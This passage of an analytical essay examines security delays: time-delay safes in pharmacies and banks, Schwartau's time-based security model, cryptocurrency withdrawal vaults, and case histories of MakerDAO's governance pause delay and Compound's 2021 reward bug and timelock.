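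Italian banks rely largely on security devices that robbers cannot see. Mastrobuoni and Rivers include time-delay mechanisms, alarms and devices that trace banknotes among these. A hidden delay cannot discourage a robber from choosing a particular bank, but it can limit how much they take, and Mastrobuoni found smaller hauls in banks where more of the devices were hidden. Robbed banks had slightly more security devices than the average bank, 7.2 against 6.7. Banks tend to install new devices after a robbery, so a simple comparison of protected and unprotected banks could wrongly suggest that security attracts robbers.

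### Staff, other shops and the wait

A robber who waits for a time-delay safe to open spends longer with the staff, and British Columbia's pharmacy regulator reported that 92 percent of the province's pharmacy robberies involved weapons. Pharmacy Connection, the magazine of Ontario's pharmacy regulator, reports that people in the province have argued on social media that the safes increase the danger. Ontario's regulator supports the safes because, it says, robberies declined in other provinces that required them.

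The two positions are compatible. If the number of robberies falls by 80 percent, each remaining robbery would have to be five times as dangerous for the total harm to staff to stay the same. That seems unlikely when most robbers want to leave within minutes, but robbery counts can't confirm this because they don't show how many people were hurt. A pharmacist in INsauga's *New safes meant to prevent drug robberies won’t stop everyone* knew of colleagues whom robbers had targeted despite the safes, but she still expected the safes to be an effective deterrent.

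There is some evidence that robberies move elsewhere. After the large chains in Indiana installed the safes, criminals turned to smaller suburban pharmacies that they knew might not have them, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Indiana Pharmacy Robberies Increase Amid Stronger Restrictions on Opioid Prescriptions*. A drop in robberies at one chain's stores may therefore overstate the benefit to the city. Requiring the safes in every pharmacy in a province leaves no easier pharmacies nearby, although robbers could still turn to other kinds of business.

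Time-delay safes slow pharmacies only slightly. One Ontario pharmacy tells patients that a narcotic prescription will take at least five minutes, and its manager reports little effect on waiting times in Pharmacy Connection's *Opioids, Safety & Security*. Pharmacy chains in Alberta described the effect on their work as minimal and manageable, according to the Ontario Pharmacists Association's *Time delay Safes in Community Pharmacies* (2023). Some Alberta pharmacists complained at first about the expense and the wait.

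Staff can avoid the wait by leaving the safe open, but this also removes the protection. The safe was open in all three of Calgary's pharmacy robberies in 2023. British Columbia's pharmacy regulator tells pharmacists not to leave their safes open through the day. It reported in 2016 that robbers had not reached the narcotics wherever staff correctly used a safe with a five-minute delay.

A delay can also hold up the people who come to help. In February 2026, security guards in Milan saw a man on camera trying to break into deposit boxes in a bank vault at about nine in the evening. Euronews (2026) reported that the police could not get in because the keys to the vault were in a time-delay safe that would not open until eight the next morning. Firefighters spent hours breaking into the safe. The man was trapped for nine hours, and nobody was hurt. The guards had detected the break-in as it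 happened, but the delay added hours to the response. Those hours could have been fatal if the man had been ill or there had been a fire.

### When the attack is invisible

A robbery is obvious as soon as it starts, but a break-in to a computer system may go unnoticed for months. Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security*, looked for real protection, detection and reaction times in a public database of data breaches. Of 1,795 incidents involving hacking or malicious software, only 150 had an exact discovery time. These times ranged from 10 hours to six years and averaged 198 days. The victims discovered about 23 percent of the breaches within 20 days and 33 percent within 60.

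Protection times were much rarer. Four incidents had exact figures for both how long the thief took to get the data out and how long the victim took to notice. The thief finished first in all four, and in one case took two months while the victim took a year to notice. Four cases are too few for a general estimate, but they are what one would expect if protection time (P) is often shorter than detection time (D) alone, in which case even an instant reaction would come too late.

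The paper then turns Schwartau's rule into a game. An attacker tries to take over a system every A units of time, and a defender checks it every C units. Neither knows exactly when the other will move. An attack takes time P to succeed. A check made after that takes time D to find the attack and time R to restore the system. Each side tries to maximize its time in control of the system minus the cost of its own moves.

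If checks are frequent compared with attacks, the defender controls the system for this share of the time:

1 − (C/2 + D + R)/A

On average, the attacker succeeds half a check interval before the next useful check, then keeps control during detection and reaction. Suppose attacks come every 100 days and checks every 10, protection lasts three days, detection takes two and reaction takes one. The defender then has control 92 percent of the time. Cutting detection by a day raises this to 93 percent, while adding a day of protection leaves it unchanged.

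If checks are rare, the share is instead

(A/2 + P)/C

With attacks every 10 days and checks every 100 days, the defender has control 8 percent of the time. At these rates, an extra day of protection adds one percentage point, and faster detection or reaction adds nothing. The paper concludes that defenders should invest in detection and reaction if they check often, and in protection if they check rarely.

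Checks also burden the defender. Suppose attacks come every A days, and making one check is as bad for the defender as losing control for k days. When attacks are infrequent enough, the best interval between checks is √(2Ak) days. For example, if a check is as bad as losing control for half a day, and attacks come every 100 days, the defender should check every 10 days. If attacks come a quarter as often, the defender should check half as often.

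Protection time can be irrelevant in the model, even though it is built on Schwartau's rule, because the defender detects an attack only after it has succeeded. A longer P therefore only postpones the loss. The model also treats P, D and R as constants, although the paper's own data show discovery times that vary from hours to years. A deliberate delay is most useful when the attack becomes visible at the start of the wait.

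### Withdrawals of digital money

Some companies that hold cryptocurrency for customers offer accounts called vaults, which release money only a day or two after a withdrawal request. The company notifies the customer of the request immediately, and the customer can cancel it. The customer may not have noticed that a thief stole their password months earlier, but the thief's request triggers a notification, so the time to detect the theft depends on how often the customer reads their messages.

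Companies also suspend withdrawals after a customer changes a password or adds a new destination address. A thief who takes over an account often does one of these first, to lock out the owner or direct the money elsewhere. The suspension gives the owner time to respond to a warning about the change. It also delays honest customers who have just replaced a forgotten password and need their money that day.

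An owner can build a similar vault on a blockchain without relying on a company. The rules of the vault give one key the power to start a withdrawal and another the power to cancel it during the delay. In a common design, cancelling sends the money to a backup address whose key the owner keeps offline. A theft then goes as follows:

1. The thief steals the first key and starts a withdrawal, which appears on the public ledger.
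2. A monitoring program sees a withdrawal that the owner did not request, and sends an alert.
3. The owner, or someone the owner trusts, uses the cancel key before the delay ends.
4. The money moves to the backup address, which the thief cannot use.

Sending the money to a new address matters because the thief still has the first key. If cancelling left the money in the vault, the thief could keep starting withdrawals until the owner missed one.

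Somebody who steals only the cancel key cannot take the money, though they can disrupt legitimate withdrawals. The owner can therefore give a copy of the key to a monitoring service at fairly low risk, and the service can respond while the owner is asleep. This shortens R without shortening the delay. Without such a service, a vault with a two-day delay protects an owner who checks messages every evening, but not one who goes hiking for a week.

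### The average and the worst case

The hiker illustrates the main objection to how people apply Schwartau's rule. An attacker who can choose when to strike will choose a time when nobody is ready, so P has to exceed the longest likely D + R, not the average. Schwartau mentions that notifying the security staff can take as long as 64 hours, from five o'clock on a Friday afternoon to nine on Monday morning, but the calculation for the network uses an average of two minutes.

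Early on a Monday in February 2014, an Ethiopian Airlines co-pilot told ground control that he had hijacked his own plane, which landed in Geneva at 6:02. His report made the hijacking easy to detect, but Farhang and Grossklags note that the Swiss air force could not send an escort because it did not operate before eight on weekdays. A fast average response during office hours would have made no difference.

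Even when the attacker does not choose the time, the average response time is a poor target for the delay. If response times follow the exponential distribution used in the cost model, a delay equal to the average stops only 63 percent of bad actions. Stopping 99 percent takes a delay 4.6 times as long, or 55 hours when the average is 12 hours.

A delay cannot cover every case, because there is no firm upper limit on how long people may take to respond. Schwartau aims to reduce risk to an acceptable level, not to eliminate it. Shortening the longest response time may also be cheaper than setting a delay long enough to cover it. An organisation that closes for the weekend needs a delay of more than 64 hours to be sure that someone will see a request made on Friday evening. If waiting costs $1,000 an hour, as in the earlier example, extending a 24-hour delay to 64 hours adds $40,000 to the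 cost of every action, including those that begin midweek. The organisation could instead pay someone to be on call at weekends, or pause the countdown while the office is closed.

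## MakerDAO and Sky: one delay changed many times

MakerDAO, a lending project on the Ethereum blockchain, has changed the length of a single delay at least 12 times since 2019. The delay has ranged from zero to 72 hours. Borrowers lock up ether or other tokens as collateral and receive Dai, a token meant to be worth one dollar. Holders of a separate token, MKR, vote on interest rates, collateral rules and changes to the code. The project is now called Sky and is replacing MKR with a token called SKY.

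### How the delay works

Holders vote by putting their MKR behind a proposal, which passes once it has more support than the last proposal that passed. Recent proposals expire if they do not pass within 30 days. A proposal that passes then waits for a period called the governance pause delay. The same delay applies to almost every change, according to MakerDAO's *Governance Pause Delay*, so a small cut in interest rates waits as long as a proposal to give away all the collateral.

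If a harmful proposal passes, MKR holders can vote to cancel it during the delay, and the cancellation takes effect immediately. A minority of holders can instead shut down the whole system by giving up a set number of tokens. Dai holders can then exchange their Dai for a share of the collateral. Users can also use the delay to leave by selling their Dai or repaying their loans.

Cancellation requires outvoting the attacker, so it works best against someone who controls votes only briefly. Against a lasting majority, the other holders can only shut the system down or leave. In October 2021 a shutdown required 75,000 MKR, but holders voted with only 40,000 to 50,000 MKR in a typical week, according to a participant in the public call recorded in MakerDAO's *Episode 163* (2021). Opponents of a hostile majority would have had two days to gather the 75,000 MKR.

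As with the timelock code described earlier, a change to the delay must wait out the existing delay, so an attacker cannot begin by cutting it to zero. The rule also makes a cut nearly useless in a short crisis. If holders vote to cut the delay from 48 hours to 16, the cut takes effect after 48 hours, and the earliest change to benefit from it takes effect 16 hours later, 64 hours after the vote.

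### The changes since 2019

Most of the lengths below come from the votes that set them, such as MakerDAO's *Raising GSM Pause Delay, Recognized Delegate Compensation, DAI and MKR Streams* (2023), MakerDAO's *Increase GSM Pause Delay, Increase Spark MetaMorpho Vault Maximum Debt Ceiling* (2024) and Sky's *STAR2 Allocation System Updates, Increase GSM Pause Delay* (2025). The text of each recent vote states the delay in force at the time, which confirms that the previous change took effect.

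| Date | Hours | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2019 | 0 | Launch of the current system |
| 13 December 2019 | 0 (vote for 24 failed) | Zoltu's warning |
| 21 February 2020 | 0 to 24 | Flash-loan attack on another lender |
| 15 March 2020 | 24 to 4 | Market crash |
| Between April and October 2020 | 4 to 12 | Aftermath of the crash |
| 30 October 2020 | 12 to 72 | Flash loan used in a vote |
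| Between December 2020 and October 2021 | 72 to 48 | New code had blocked flash-loan votes |
| 11 March 2023 | 48 to 16 | Bank failure |
| 5 April 2023 | 16 to 48 | Return to the earlier length |
| 8 March 2024 | 48 to 16 | Pressure to adjust interest rates quickly |
| 4 April 2024 | 16 to 30 | Partial return |
| 18 February 2025 | 30 to 18 | Alleged takeover attempt |
| 30 April 2025 | 18 to 48 | Return to the earlier length |
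| Between May 2025 and April 2026 | 48 to 24 | Not stated |
| 27 April 2026 | 24 to 48 (proposed) | Poll on the project's rulebook |

As of December 2026, the delay is probably 48 hours. The April poll, Sky's *Atlas Edit Weekly Cycle Proposal* (2026), needed at least 480 million SKY in favour. It probably passed, since five later polls listed by Sky, from August and September, each drew more than 6.4 billion in favour. None of the five proposed another length. But a poll of this kind changes only the rulebook. The program keeps its old delay until another vote changes the setting, so the delay could still be 24 hours.

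### The argument for zero

In early December 2019, the freelance developer Micah Zoltu warned that anyone with about $20 million of MKR could steal $340 million of ether. The thief would write a proposal that sent all the ether collateral to their own account, vote for it and carry it out at once. The foundation behind MakerDAO replied that month, in a post titled *Governance Polls*, that the community had already considered this danger but that publicity had made an attack more likely. It therefore brought forward a vote on a 24-hour delay.

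The vote failed. Mariano Conti, MakerDAO's head of smart contracts, suggested two reasons in The Block's *MakerDAO stakeholders vote down security proposal to address ETH collateral risk* (2020). It was close to the holidays, and some holders had come to agree with the original choice of no delay. The engineers had worried about both a bug in the new system and an attack through a vote, but judged the bug "much more likely". A 24-hour delay would have made them wait at least a day to fix it. Conti expected the risk from bugs to fall as the system kept running, and thought MakerDAO could then consider a delay.

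The engineers had good reason to worry about bugs. In April 2019, OpenZeppelin (2019) had found a critical one in MakerDAO's vote-counting contract, which held more than $100 million.

But even if a bug is more likely than an attack, a delay of zero may not be justified, because a quick repair helps only if the defenders find the bug before a thief does. Suppose that the system would lose all its collateral in either event, that a delayed repair would always come too late, and that a 24-hour delay would stop 86 percent of attacks, as it would if catching them took 12 hours on average. If defenders always found the bug first, no delay would be better whenever bugs were at least 0.86 times as likely as attacks. If they found only one bug in five first, bugs would have to be more than four times as likely as attacks for no delay to be better.

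Anyone can also read a repair's code during the delay, work out which flaw it corrects and exploit that flaw before the repair takes effect. MakerDAO's engineers devised a "dark fix" to avoid this. Holders vote on a digital fingerprint of the repair, while trusted reviewers who have read the code vouch for it. The code stays hidden until the delay ends. This reduces the danger of waiting, but holders have to approve a change they cannot read, which an attacker would also want them to do.

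### Flash loans and the first delay

MakerDAO reconsidered its delay in February 2020, after flash-loan attacks on another lending project, bZx. A flash loan needs no collateral because the borrower has to repay it within the same transaction. Without a delay, a thief could in principle have borrowed MKR, passed a proposal, taken MakerDAO's collateral and returned the MKR in one transaction. With a delay, the thief has to return the MKR before the proposal can take effect. The proposal stays in the queue, though, so somebody still has to cancel it.

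An attack was not yet practical. In MakerDAO's *Episode 74*, the record of a call on 20 February, one participant counted about 13,000 MKR available on various markets, while 150,000 MKR was committed to the leading proposal. Holders had moved their tokens to that proposal to make it harder for an attacker to outvote them, so a different proposal failed for lack of support. Going without a delay had therefore begun to slow ordinary decisions, as a delay also does.

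The participants agreed to hold another vote on a 24-hour delay, which they had long planned. When the host asked whether 24 hours was enough, an engineer explained when the delay would begin and what holders could do during it, but not how long they would need. A colleague said that after a flash-loan attack, the team would publicise a ready-made cancelling proposal on social media and ask holders to move their MKR behind it. The campaign to guard the leading proposal had just shown that holders could respond to such an appeal.

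Within weeks of holders approving the delay, it hindered MakerDAO's response to a crash. The price of ether crashed on 12 March 2020, and network congestion disrupted the auctions in which MakerDAO sold collateral from failed loans. Changing the auction settings might have helped, but the change would have taken effect a day later. Christopher Mooney, one of the engineers, recalled on the October 2021 call that "our hands were tied". Niklas Kunkel, another participant, said the crash was over in 12 hours. MakerDAO's *Executive Vote* (2020) of 15 March cut the delay to four hours, which in a 12-hour crash would have left eight hours to agree on a change that could take effect before the crash ended.

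Conti was right that a need for speed would arise before a theft through a vote, but the need came from the market rather than from a bug. The foundation's December post had listed market panic among the reasons for starting with a delay of zero. A delay of zero might have reduced the losses in March. It would also have left MakerDAO open to Zoltu's attack while it lasted, and the lack of a theft in the first three months is weak evidence of how likely one was.

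### Twelve hours to 72

In October 2020 the team behind a project called BProtocol used a flash loan to borrow about $7 million of MKR and swing a MakerDAO vote in its own favour, according to cryptonewz's *MakerDAO Members Voting on a Safeguard Against BProtocol Flash Loan-Type Attack* (2020). MakerDAO's *Maker DsChief 1.2 Governance Security Update Requires MKR Holder Actions* notes that the proposal might have passed anyway. No money was stolen, but the vote showed that it was possible to vote with a flash loan.

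MakerDAO's *Executive Vote* (2020) of 30 October raised the delay from 12 hours to 72. The same vote removed two emergency modules that let holders freeze price feeds or liquidations without waiting, because an attacker with a flash loan could also have used them. The longer delay's stated purpose was to give holders enough time to react, but the proposal does not explain why they needed 72 hours.

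The engineers regarded 72 hours as temporary. In MakerDAO's *Episode 117* (2020), Mooney said they were working on a way to prevent flash-loan voting and might then shorten the delay again. MakerDAO adopted a new voting contract for this purpose in December, after the 72-hour delay. The delay was back to 48 hours by October 2021.

### Two days or four

On the October 2021 call, participants argued about a proposal to double the delay to four days. Kunkel supported it, arguing that two days was already too long to help with most bugs and hacks, which were over within minutes or hours. Another two days would therefore do little more harm, but would give holders much more time to organise against a hostile proposal.

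If nearly all the harm from waiting occurs in the first day, a 24-hour delay does almost as much harm as a four-day delay and gives far less protection. The best delay is then either very short or fairly long. A delay in between can be worse than both, as it was for the organisation in the cost model that could not react in less than 24 hours.

A participant named Wouter objected that some emergencies last for days. For example, Ether might crash twice in one week, and MakerDAO would want to change its rules in between. Another engineer recalled that during a crash in May 2021, MakerDAO hit an overall lending limit and nobody could create new Dai for two or three days. A four-day delay would have outlasted that problem.

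The length of the delay also affected other risk settings. A participant called monet-supply explained that the risk team looked at how much USDC, another dollar token, MakerDAO could take in before a vote could stop it. At up to $1 billion a day, that could reach $2 billion with a two-day delay and $4 billion with a four-day delay. A longer delay might therefore require tighter daily limits, which would restrict ordinary users even when nobody was attacking.

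LongForWisdom, a pseudonymous governance facilitator, made the best argument for a particular length. LongForWisdom preferred three days because an attacker can time a 48-hour delay to fall entirely within a weekend, but 72 hours always includes a working day, apart from holidays. LongForWisdom called four days "a bit arbitrary". Wouter complained that nobody had listed the risks and that the group was relying on its memory of recent events. MakerDAO did not adopt the four-day delay, and the delay was still 48 hours in March 2023.

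Many MakerDAO proposals also include a rule that they can take effect only during office hours, which for the April 2025 proposal were 14:00 to 21:00 UTC, Monday to Friday. If a proposal with this rule and an 18-hour delay passes at 22:00 UTC on a Friday, it has to wait 64 hours, until 14:00 UTC on Monday. But whoever writes a proposal chooses whether to include the rule, and an attacker would leave it out. The rule therefore slows legitimate changes without giving anyone more time to stop a hostile one.

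### A rescue that came before the vote took effect

On 7 March 2023, *MIP121* (prose11, 2023) proposed raising the delay from 48 hours to 72 because responding to an attack within 48 hours seemed difficult. Four days later, MakerDAO's *Emergency Parameter Changes* (2023) cut the delay to 16 hours.

In between, Silicon Valley Bank had failed. Circle, which issues USDC, disclosed that it had money there, and USDC fell as low as 86 cents, according to the Federal Reserve (2025). MakerDAO let anyone exchange one USDC for one Dai without a fee, up to 950 million a day. At the lowest price, a full day's exchanges would have brought in USDC worth $133 million less than the Dai issued for it. The emergency proposal lowered the limit to 250 million, which would have reduced that gap to $35 million, and added a 1 percent fee.

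The new limit had to wait 48 hours. It was due to take effect on 13 March at 16:14 UTC, according to Unchained (2023). US authorities announced their rescue about 18 hours earlier, on Sunday evening in Washington. USDC recovered, so MakerDAO avoided a large permanent loss, but it spent the worst of the crisis under the old limit.

The cut to 16 hours also came too late, because no change could have benefited from it until the morning of 14 March, about 34 hours after the rescue. MakerDAO had described the cut as temporary, but it did not vote to restore the 48-hour delay until 5 April. For about three weeks, holders therefore had a third of the usual time to stop an attack.

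A year later, on 8 March 2024, holders approved another cut from 48 hours to 16, and MakerDAO's *Maker Governance Voting Portal* (2024) shows that it took effect 48 hours and one minute afterwards. The cut was meant to make later adjustments faster, according to CoinGape's *Maker DAO To Welcome Crucial Update To Wade Off Demand Shock* (2024). Holders took 27 days to vote on a longer delay, and that vote raised it only to 30 hours. After the cut of February 2025, they took 71 days to vote on a longer delay.

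### Why the 2025 threat led to a shorter delay

Sky's *Out-of-Schedule Executive Vote* (2025) cut the delay from 30 hours to 18 to protect the project from "potential governance attacks". In 2020, holders had responded to the same kind of threat by making the delay six times longer. The 2025 proposal does not explain how a shorter delay would help.

The attacker people feared in 2020 would control a majority for only a moment before having to return the borrowed tokens. Honest holders would still have the votes to cancel the proposal, and a longer delay gave them more time to do so.

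In 2025, the project's leaders feared losing control of it. Rune Christensen, the founder, alleged that a critic known as PaperImperium was cooperating with investors who wanted influence over the project, according to Blockworks' *Emergency Sky proposal sparks governance debate*. PaperImperium denied this and called it an ordinary policy dispute. The emergency proposal also let MKR holders borrow more against their tokens by cutting the collateral required for a $100 loan from $200 of MKR to $125. PaperImperium said that Christensen used the new terms to move loans from other lenders to Sky, "where his collateral can vote".

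A delay slows whoever is winning votes, so a longer one helps the defenders when an attacker is winning. When the defenders are winning but expect a challenge, a shorter delay lets their next countermeasure take effect sooner. Shortening the delay was also risky, because a challenger who won the following vote would have had to wait only 18 hours, and users would have had 12 fewer hours to leave. Critics suspected that the measures served to consolidate the leadership's control. Outsiders cannot easily tell such a motive from genuine defence, because a shorter delay would help with either.

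### Numbers that other projects use

Two days is a common choice elsewhere. Compound, another lending project, wrote a two-day minimum into its timelock code. Uniswap, a token exchange, adopted similar code with the same two days when it introduced token voting in 2020. A project that reuses code may keep its numbers without examining them, so the popularity of two days is weak evidence that many projects independently found it suitable. LongForWisdom's objection about weekends applies to all these projects.

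The same two-day delay can also give users different amounts of warning, depending on how voting works. Compound and Uniswap keep a vote open for several days before the timelock starts, so users can see a hostile proposal coming. A MakerDAO proposal can pass as soon as enough MKR backs it, so the pause delay may be the only warning. Some projects, including Lido and Aave, do not use the same delay for every decision.

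Conti said on the February 2020 call that bZx had once had a delay but removed it to fix bugs. MakerDAO's own older system, still running alongside the new one, had no delay. A thief who took it over could have created unlimited amounts of its token, Sai, and exchanged them for Dai, so the engineers suggested a lower cap on these exchanges. The cap would have limited the damage even if nobody noticed the attack.

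MakerDAO has used nine different delay lengths. It did not simply copy them, but it does not appear to have calculated them either. An argument about relative risks supported the zero delay, and the weekend argument supports 72 hours, although LongForWisdom made it a year after the vote. The proposals for 16, 18 and 30 hours explain at most why the delay should be shorter or longer, not why it should be that exact length. To derive a length, the project would need to estimate how long holders take to assemble enough votes for a cancellation. It could do this by holding drills, an idea raised in connection with dark fixes on the February 2020 call.

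That time depends heavily on a few large voters. In *Systematizing DAO Governance*, Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues (2026) studied 54 decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), projects that make decisions through token votes and code. Token holders can delegate their votes to a representative. In the median organisation, the largest delegate held about 42 percent of the delegated votes, and the ten largest held about 98 percent. In about two-thirds of the cases where the researchers could compare these votes with the minimum turnout for a valid decision, the largest delegate alone could meet that minimum.

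Such concentration can make a cancellation quick, because a project may need to reach only two or three people. But a delay can then fail if those people are asleep or travelling, or if one of them is the attacker. The survey's statistics cover voting power, turnout and token prices, not how many projects worked out the length of their timelock and how many copied it. They do suggest that few people would be watching in many projects, since only 25 of the 54 had completed a vote on any proposal in the previous year. In the other 29, a hostile proposal might go unnoticed for its whole delay.

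## Compound in 2021: a fix that had to wait

On 29 September 2021, an upgrade to Compound began letting some users claim far more reward tokens than they had earned, and the fix took more than nine days to arrive. Compound is the lending project whose two-day timelock served as a model for others. It rewards depositors and borrowers with COMP, a token that also gives its holders votes.

Every change to the program took about seven days: two for review, three for voting and two in the timelock. OpenZeppelin (2019) audited the timelock before its launch and pointed out that honest administrators could not lock down the system if they found a critical bug. Compound therefore let one account pause deposits, new loans, transfers and the seizure of collateral without waiting. That power did not cover the COMP rewards, which began in 2020, so nobody could switch them off immediately.

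### The bug

Proposal 62 was meant to let COMP holders set separate reward rates for depositors and borrowers, and to fix some older bugs. The program counts rewards somewhat as an electricity company reads a meter. Each market has an index that rises as rewards build up, and the program records the index at each user's last visit. The new reward is

(current index − index at last visit) × balance

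In a simplified example, a user with a balance of 1,000 earns 20 COMP if the index rises from 1.00 to 1.02. The index starts at one, so the code should give a user with no recorded reading a reading of one, which makes the reward start at zero. The new code did this only if the market's index was greater than one. In six markets the index was exactly one, so the missing reading counted as zero, and a user with a balance of 1,000 appeared to have earned 1,000 COMP.

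The code needed "greater than or equal to" instead of "greater than" in two places, according to Rekt's *Overcompensated*. BlockSec's *The Compound Security Incident Caused by a Bugfix* (2021) traces the mistake to the repair of an earlier bug that had left the index at zero in markets not paying rewards. Proposal 62 corrected the index for the markets but not for the users already in them.

### What the first wait missed

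Proposal 62 had been public since 21 September, according to Tom's Hardware's *Compound Labs Accidentally Gave Away $162 Million of Its COMP Token*, so people had about eight days to find the bug. The code had also run on a test network for nearly a month. The developer, Tyler Loewen, wrote in the proposal, *Split COMP rewards distribution and bug fixes*, that everything was working as expected, and he thanked several reviewers, including Compound Labs, the company that built the original program. Holders approved the proposal by 729,781 votes to zero.

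The developers had written many tests of the new reward rates and of the upgrade itself. GitHub's *Split Test Case*, a record of that work, shows that they did not add a test following a variety of existing accounts through the upgrade until after the bug had appeared. In the cost model, F(T) was close to zero for this error. Another week of waiting would probably not have helped, but a test on the right kind of account could have exposed the bug almost immediately. People noticed the bug within about three hours of the code going live.

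### From 29 September to 9 October

Users could make excess claims from about 22:20 UTC on Wednesday 29 September. By 01:49 on Thursday they had taken about 168,000 COMP, then worth around $50 million, according to The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* (2021). Someone claimed 91,000 COMP in a single transaction at 01:38, shortly after Compound Labs founder Robert Leshner tweeted about the problem. That user appeared to have no deposits in Compound and paid a fee of $154.77, according to CoinDesk's *DeFi Money Market Compound Overpays Millions in COMP Rewards in Possible Exploit* (2021).

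Leshner said the loss could not exceed 280,000 COMP. The faulty contract, called the Comptroller, held only that many, and most of the reward tokens were in a separate contract called the Reservoir.

Within hours, a developer known as Arr00 submitted Proposal 63, which would have turned off COMP rewards until someone wrote a proper repair. Late on Thursday, Leshner asked users to return the tokens and keep 10 percent as a reward. Otherwise, he said, "it’s being reported as income to the IRS", the American tax authority (PYMNTS, 2021). He later apologised for the threat. On Saturday 2 October, Compound Labs announced Proposal 64, Loewen's repair.

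The cap failed on Sunday, 3 October. The Reservoir releases half a COMP for each new block added to the blockchain, but the tokens move only when someone calls a function named "drip". Someone called it that day for the first time in about two months, which moved the backlog of 202,472.5 COMP, then worth about $66 million, into the faulty Comptroller. Five claims soon took almost 67,000 COMP, according to CoinDesk's *$22M Drained From Compound Contract That Was Hit for $80M Last Week* (2021).

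Some developers had known for days that this could happen. Contributor banteg, from another project, said the plan was to "keep shush and hope nobody discovers it for a week". Fadilpašić reported in *Compound Contract Bug Keeps Infesting Before Fix Can be Implemented* that Leshner confirmed developers had hoped one of the two proposals would take effect first. They had few other options, because any protection for the Reservoir would also have needed a vote.

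Proposal 63 was due to take effect around 7 October, but it would have disrupted other financial programs, such as Yearn, that automatically claimed COMP for their users. With rewards turned off, those claims would have failed, along with any larger transactions that contained them. A committee voting on behalf of Index Coop, a project that held COMP, opposed the proposal by three votes to one with one abstention, according to Lavi's forum post *COMP-63 & COMP-64*. Loewen also voted against it. Leshner supported it as a "tool at the community's disposal", CoinMarketCap reported. The proposal passed by 1,045,810 votes to 162,221, but Arr00 cancelled it on 6 October, during the timelock.

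Proposal 64 avoided the side effect. It corrected the faulty comparison and withheld COMP only from users who had dealt with the six affected markets, without making their transactions fail. Holders approved it by 1,037,107 votes to zero, and it entered the timelock on 7 October.

Accounts differ on when the fix took effect. *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021), from the project's own newsletter, Compound Digest, gives 8 October, while Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* (2021) gives Saturday 9 October. Time zones probably explain the difference, since early Saturday morning in UTC was still Friday evening in San Francisco, where Compound Labs had its headquarters. The newsletter also dates the cancellation of Proposal 63 a day earlier than Fadilpašić does in *Patch for the Bug-Plagued Compound Contract to be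 Executed on Saturday*. The fix therefore most likely took effect on 9 October UTC, a full two days after the vote.

### When the tokens left

Users claimed about 363,000 COMP in error. By 14 October, they had returned about 163,000 and still held about 200,000. Another 130,000 had been available, but nobody claimed it. The totals that Leshner and news reports gave at the time show roughly when the claims were made.

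| Period (UTC) | COMP claimed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First three and a half hours | 168,000 | 46% |
| Rest of 30 September to early 3 October | 119,000 | 33% |
| 3 October, after the drip | 67,000 | 18% |
| 4 October to the repair | 9,000 | 2% |

The losses came in bursts, whereas the cost of waiting rises steadily in the cost model. Almost half of the tokens had gone before anyone could have written, checked and approved even a simple fix. Only an immediate pause could have saved some of those tokens, and to stop the claim of 91,000, it would have had to come within minutes of the first public warning.

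A one-day process could have put Proposal 63 into effect around the end of 30 September or early on 1 October. That would have prevented the losses in the last two rows of the table, about 76,000 COMP, and an unknown part of the 119,000. Reports from 1 October disagree about how much was left by then. CoinMarketCap put the loss at $70 million, which at that week's prices implies that 45,000 to 75,000 of the original tokens were still in the Comptroller. But Morris (2021), in *Compound protocol bug accidentally sends $90 million to users*, gave a figure that implies nearly all of them were gone. A one-day process would therefore have saved between 76,000 and 150,000 COMP, or 21 to 41 percent of the total.

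This assumes that holders would have accepted Proposal 63 despite its side effect. If they had insisted on waiting for Proposal 64, a one-day process would have finished on 3 October, the day of the drip, and whether it saved more than the last 9,000 would have depended on a few hours' difference in timing.

The two-day timelock alone added little to the loss. Without it, Proposal 64 would have taken effect on 7 October, after most of the tokens that would ever be taken were already gone. About 136,000 COMP remained in the Comptroller after Sunday's claims. Tally, a newsletter about token voting, reported 126,000 there 18 hours before the repair, and Compound's newsletter later reported 130,000. Rounding and further drips could explain the differences. The timelock therefore added at most about 9,000 COMP to the loss, and the true figure may be close to zero.

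The five days of review and voting did far more harm than the timelock. If Compound had been able to skip those days but kept the timelock, Proposal 63 could have taken effect on 2 October, before the drip. Removing only the timelock would have brought it forward to 5 October, too late. But skipping a vote means giving someone else the power to decide, which is a bigger change than shortening a delay.

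Nobody can know how people would have behaved under a shorter process. Someone who expected a repair within a day might have called the drip function on the first night, when the bug was already public. The returned tokens also complicate the estimate, because the totals do not show when they were claimed. If most were claimed on the first night, a faster repair would have reduced the final loss by more than if most were claimed on Sunday. A single cryptocurrency exchange, ChangeNOW, returned 45,505 COMP, more than a quarter of everything recovered, after its money-laundering checks flagged a customer's request.

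It is also unclear why 130,000 COMP stayed unclaimed for almost a week. Only certain accounts could claim them, and the owners may have been honest, afraid of the tax authorities or unaware of the opportunity. If they had claimed the tokens on 8 October, the timelock would have looked very expensive.

### Leshner and the critics

Leshner rejected the idea that the incident had discredited decentralised finance (lending and trading through smart contracts). He called the incident a "wake-up call" for projects like Compound to improve how they introduce changes. The seven-day process existed to stop anyone from rushing malicious code through and to take the main decisions out of the company's hands. On this view, the testing of Proposal 62 had failed, and a better review would have made an emergency repair unnecessary.

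Tally questioned whether timelocks were worth the risk. At many projects, a few large holders still controlled the votes, so a hostile takeover was arguably less likely than a bug, and a shorter delay might be justified. MakerDAO's engineers had given a similar reason for launching without a delay in 2019. Tally also suggested a fast track requiring a larger majority, or a small group with emergency powers, which Compound's competitor Aave already had.

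Both proposals could have met a requirement for a larger majority, since Proposal 64 passed unanimously and Proposal 63 passed with 87 percent. But a fast track would have helped only by shortening the review and the vote, because the timelock caused so little of the loss. It would also have left less time for the objections that led Arr00 to cancel Proposal 63. Those objections saved users of other programs from a disruption that the proposal's author had not intended, so the second wait did give people time to catch a mistake.

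### What Compound changed

Compound put most of its effort into catching bugs before a vote. In December 2021, holders hired OpenZeppelin for a year of audits, advice and monitoring at $1 million in COMP each quarter, The Defiant reported. The arrangement has continued. In Tally's *OpenZeppelin Security Partnership* (2025), a proposal to renew its contract, the firm reported that it had reviewed more than 180 proposals and found six critical vulnerabilities in the year to June 2025. Compound III, a newer version of the lending program, also has a guardian account that can pause certain actions without a vote.

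The extra checks did not prevent another faulty upgrade. On 30 August 2022, a change to the source of Compound's price data froze its $800 million ether market, so users could no longer withdraw or borrow ether. Three firms had audited the code, but Rekt's *Compound Errors* notes that developers changed it again 26 days after the latest audit report.

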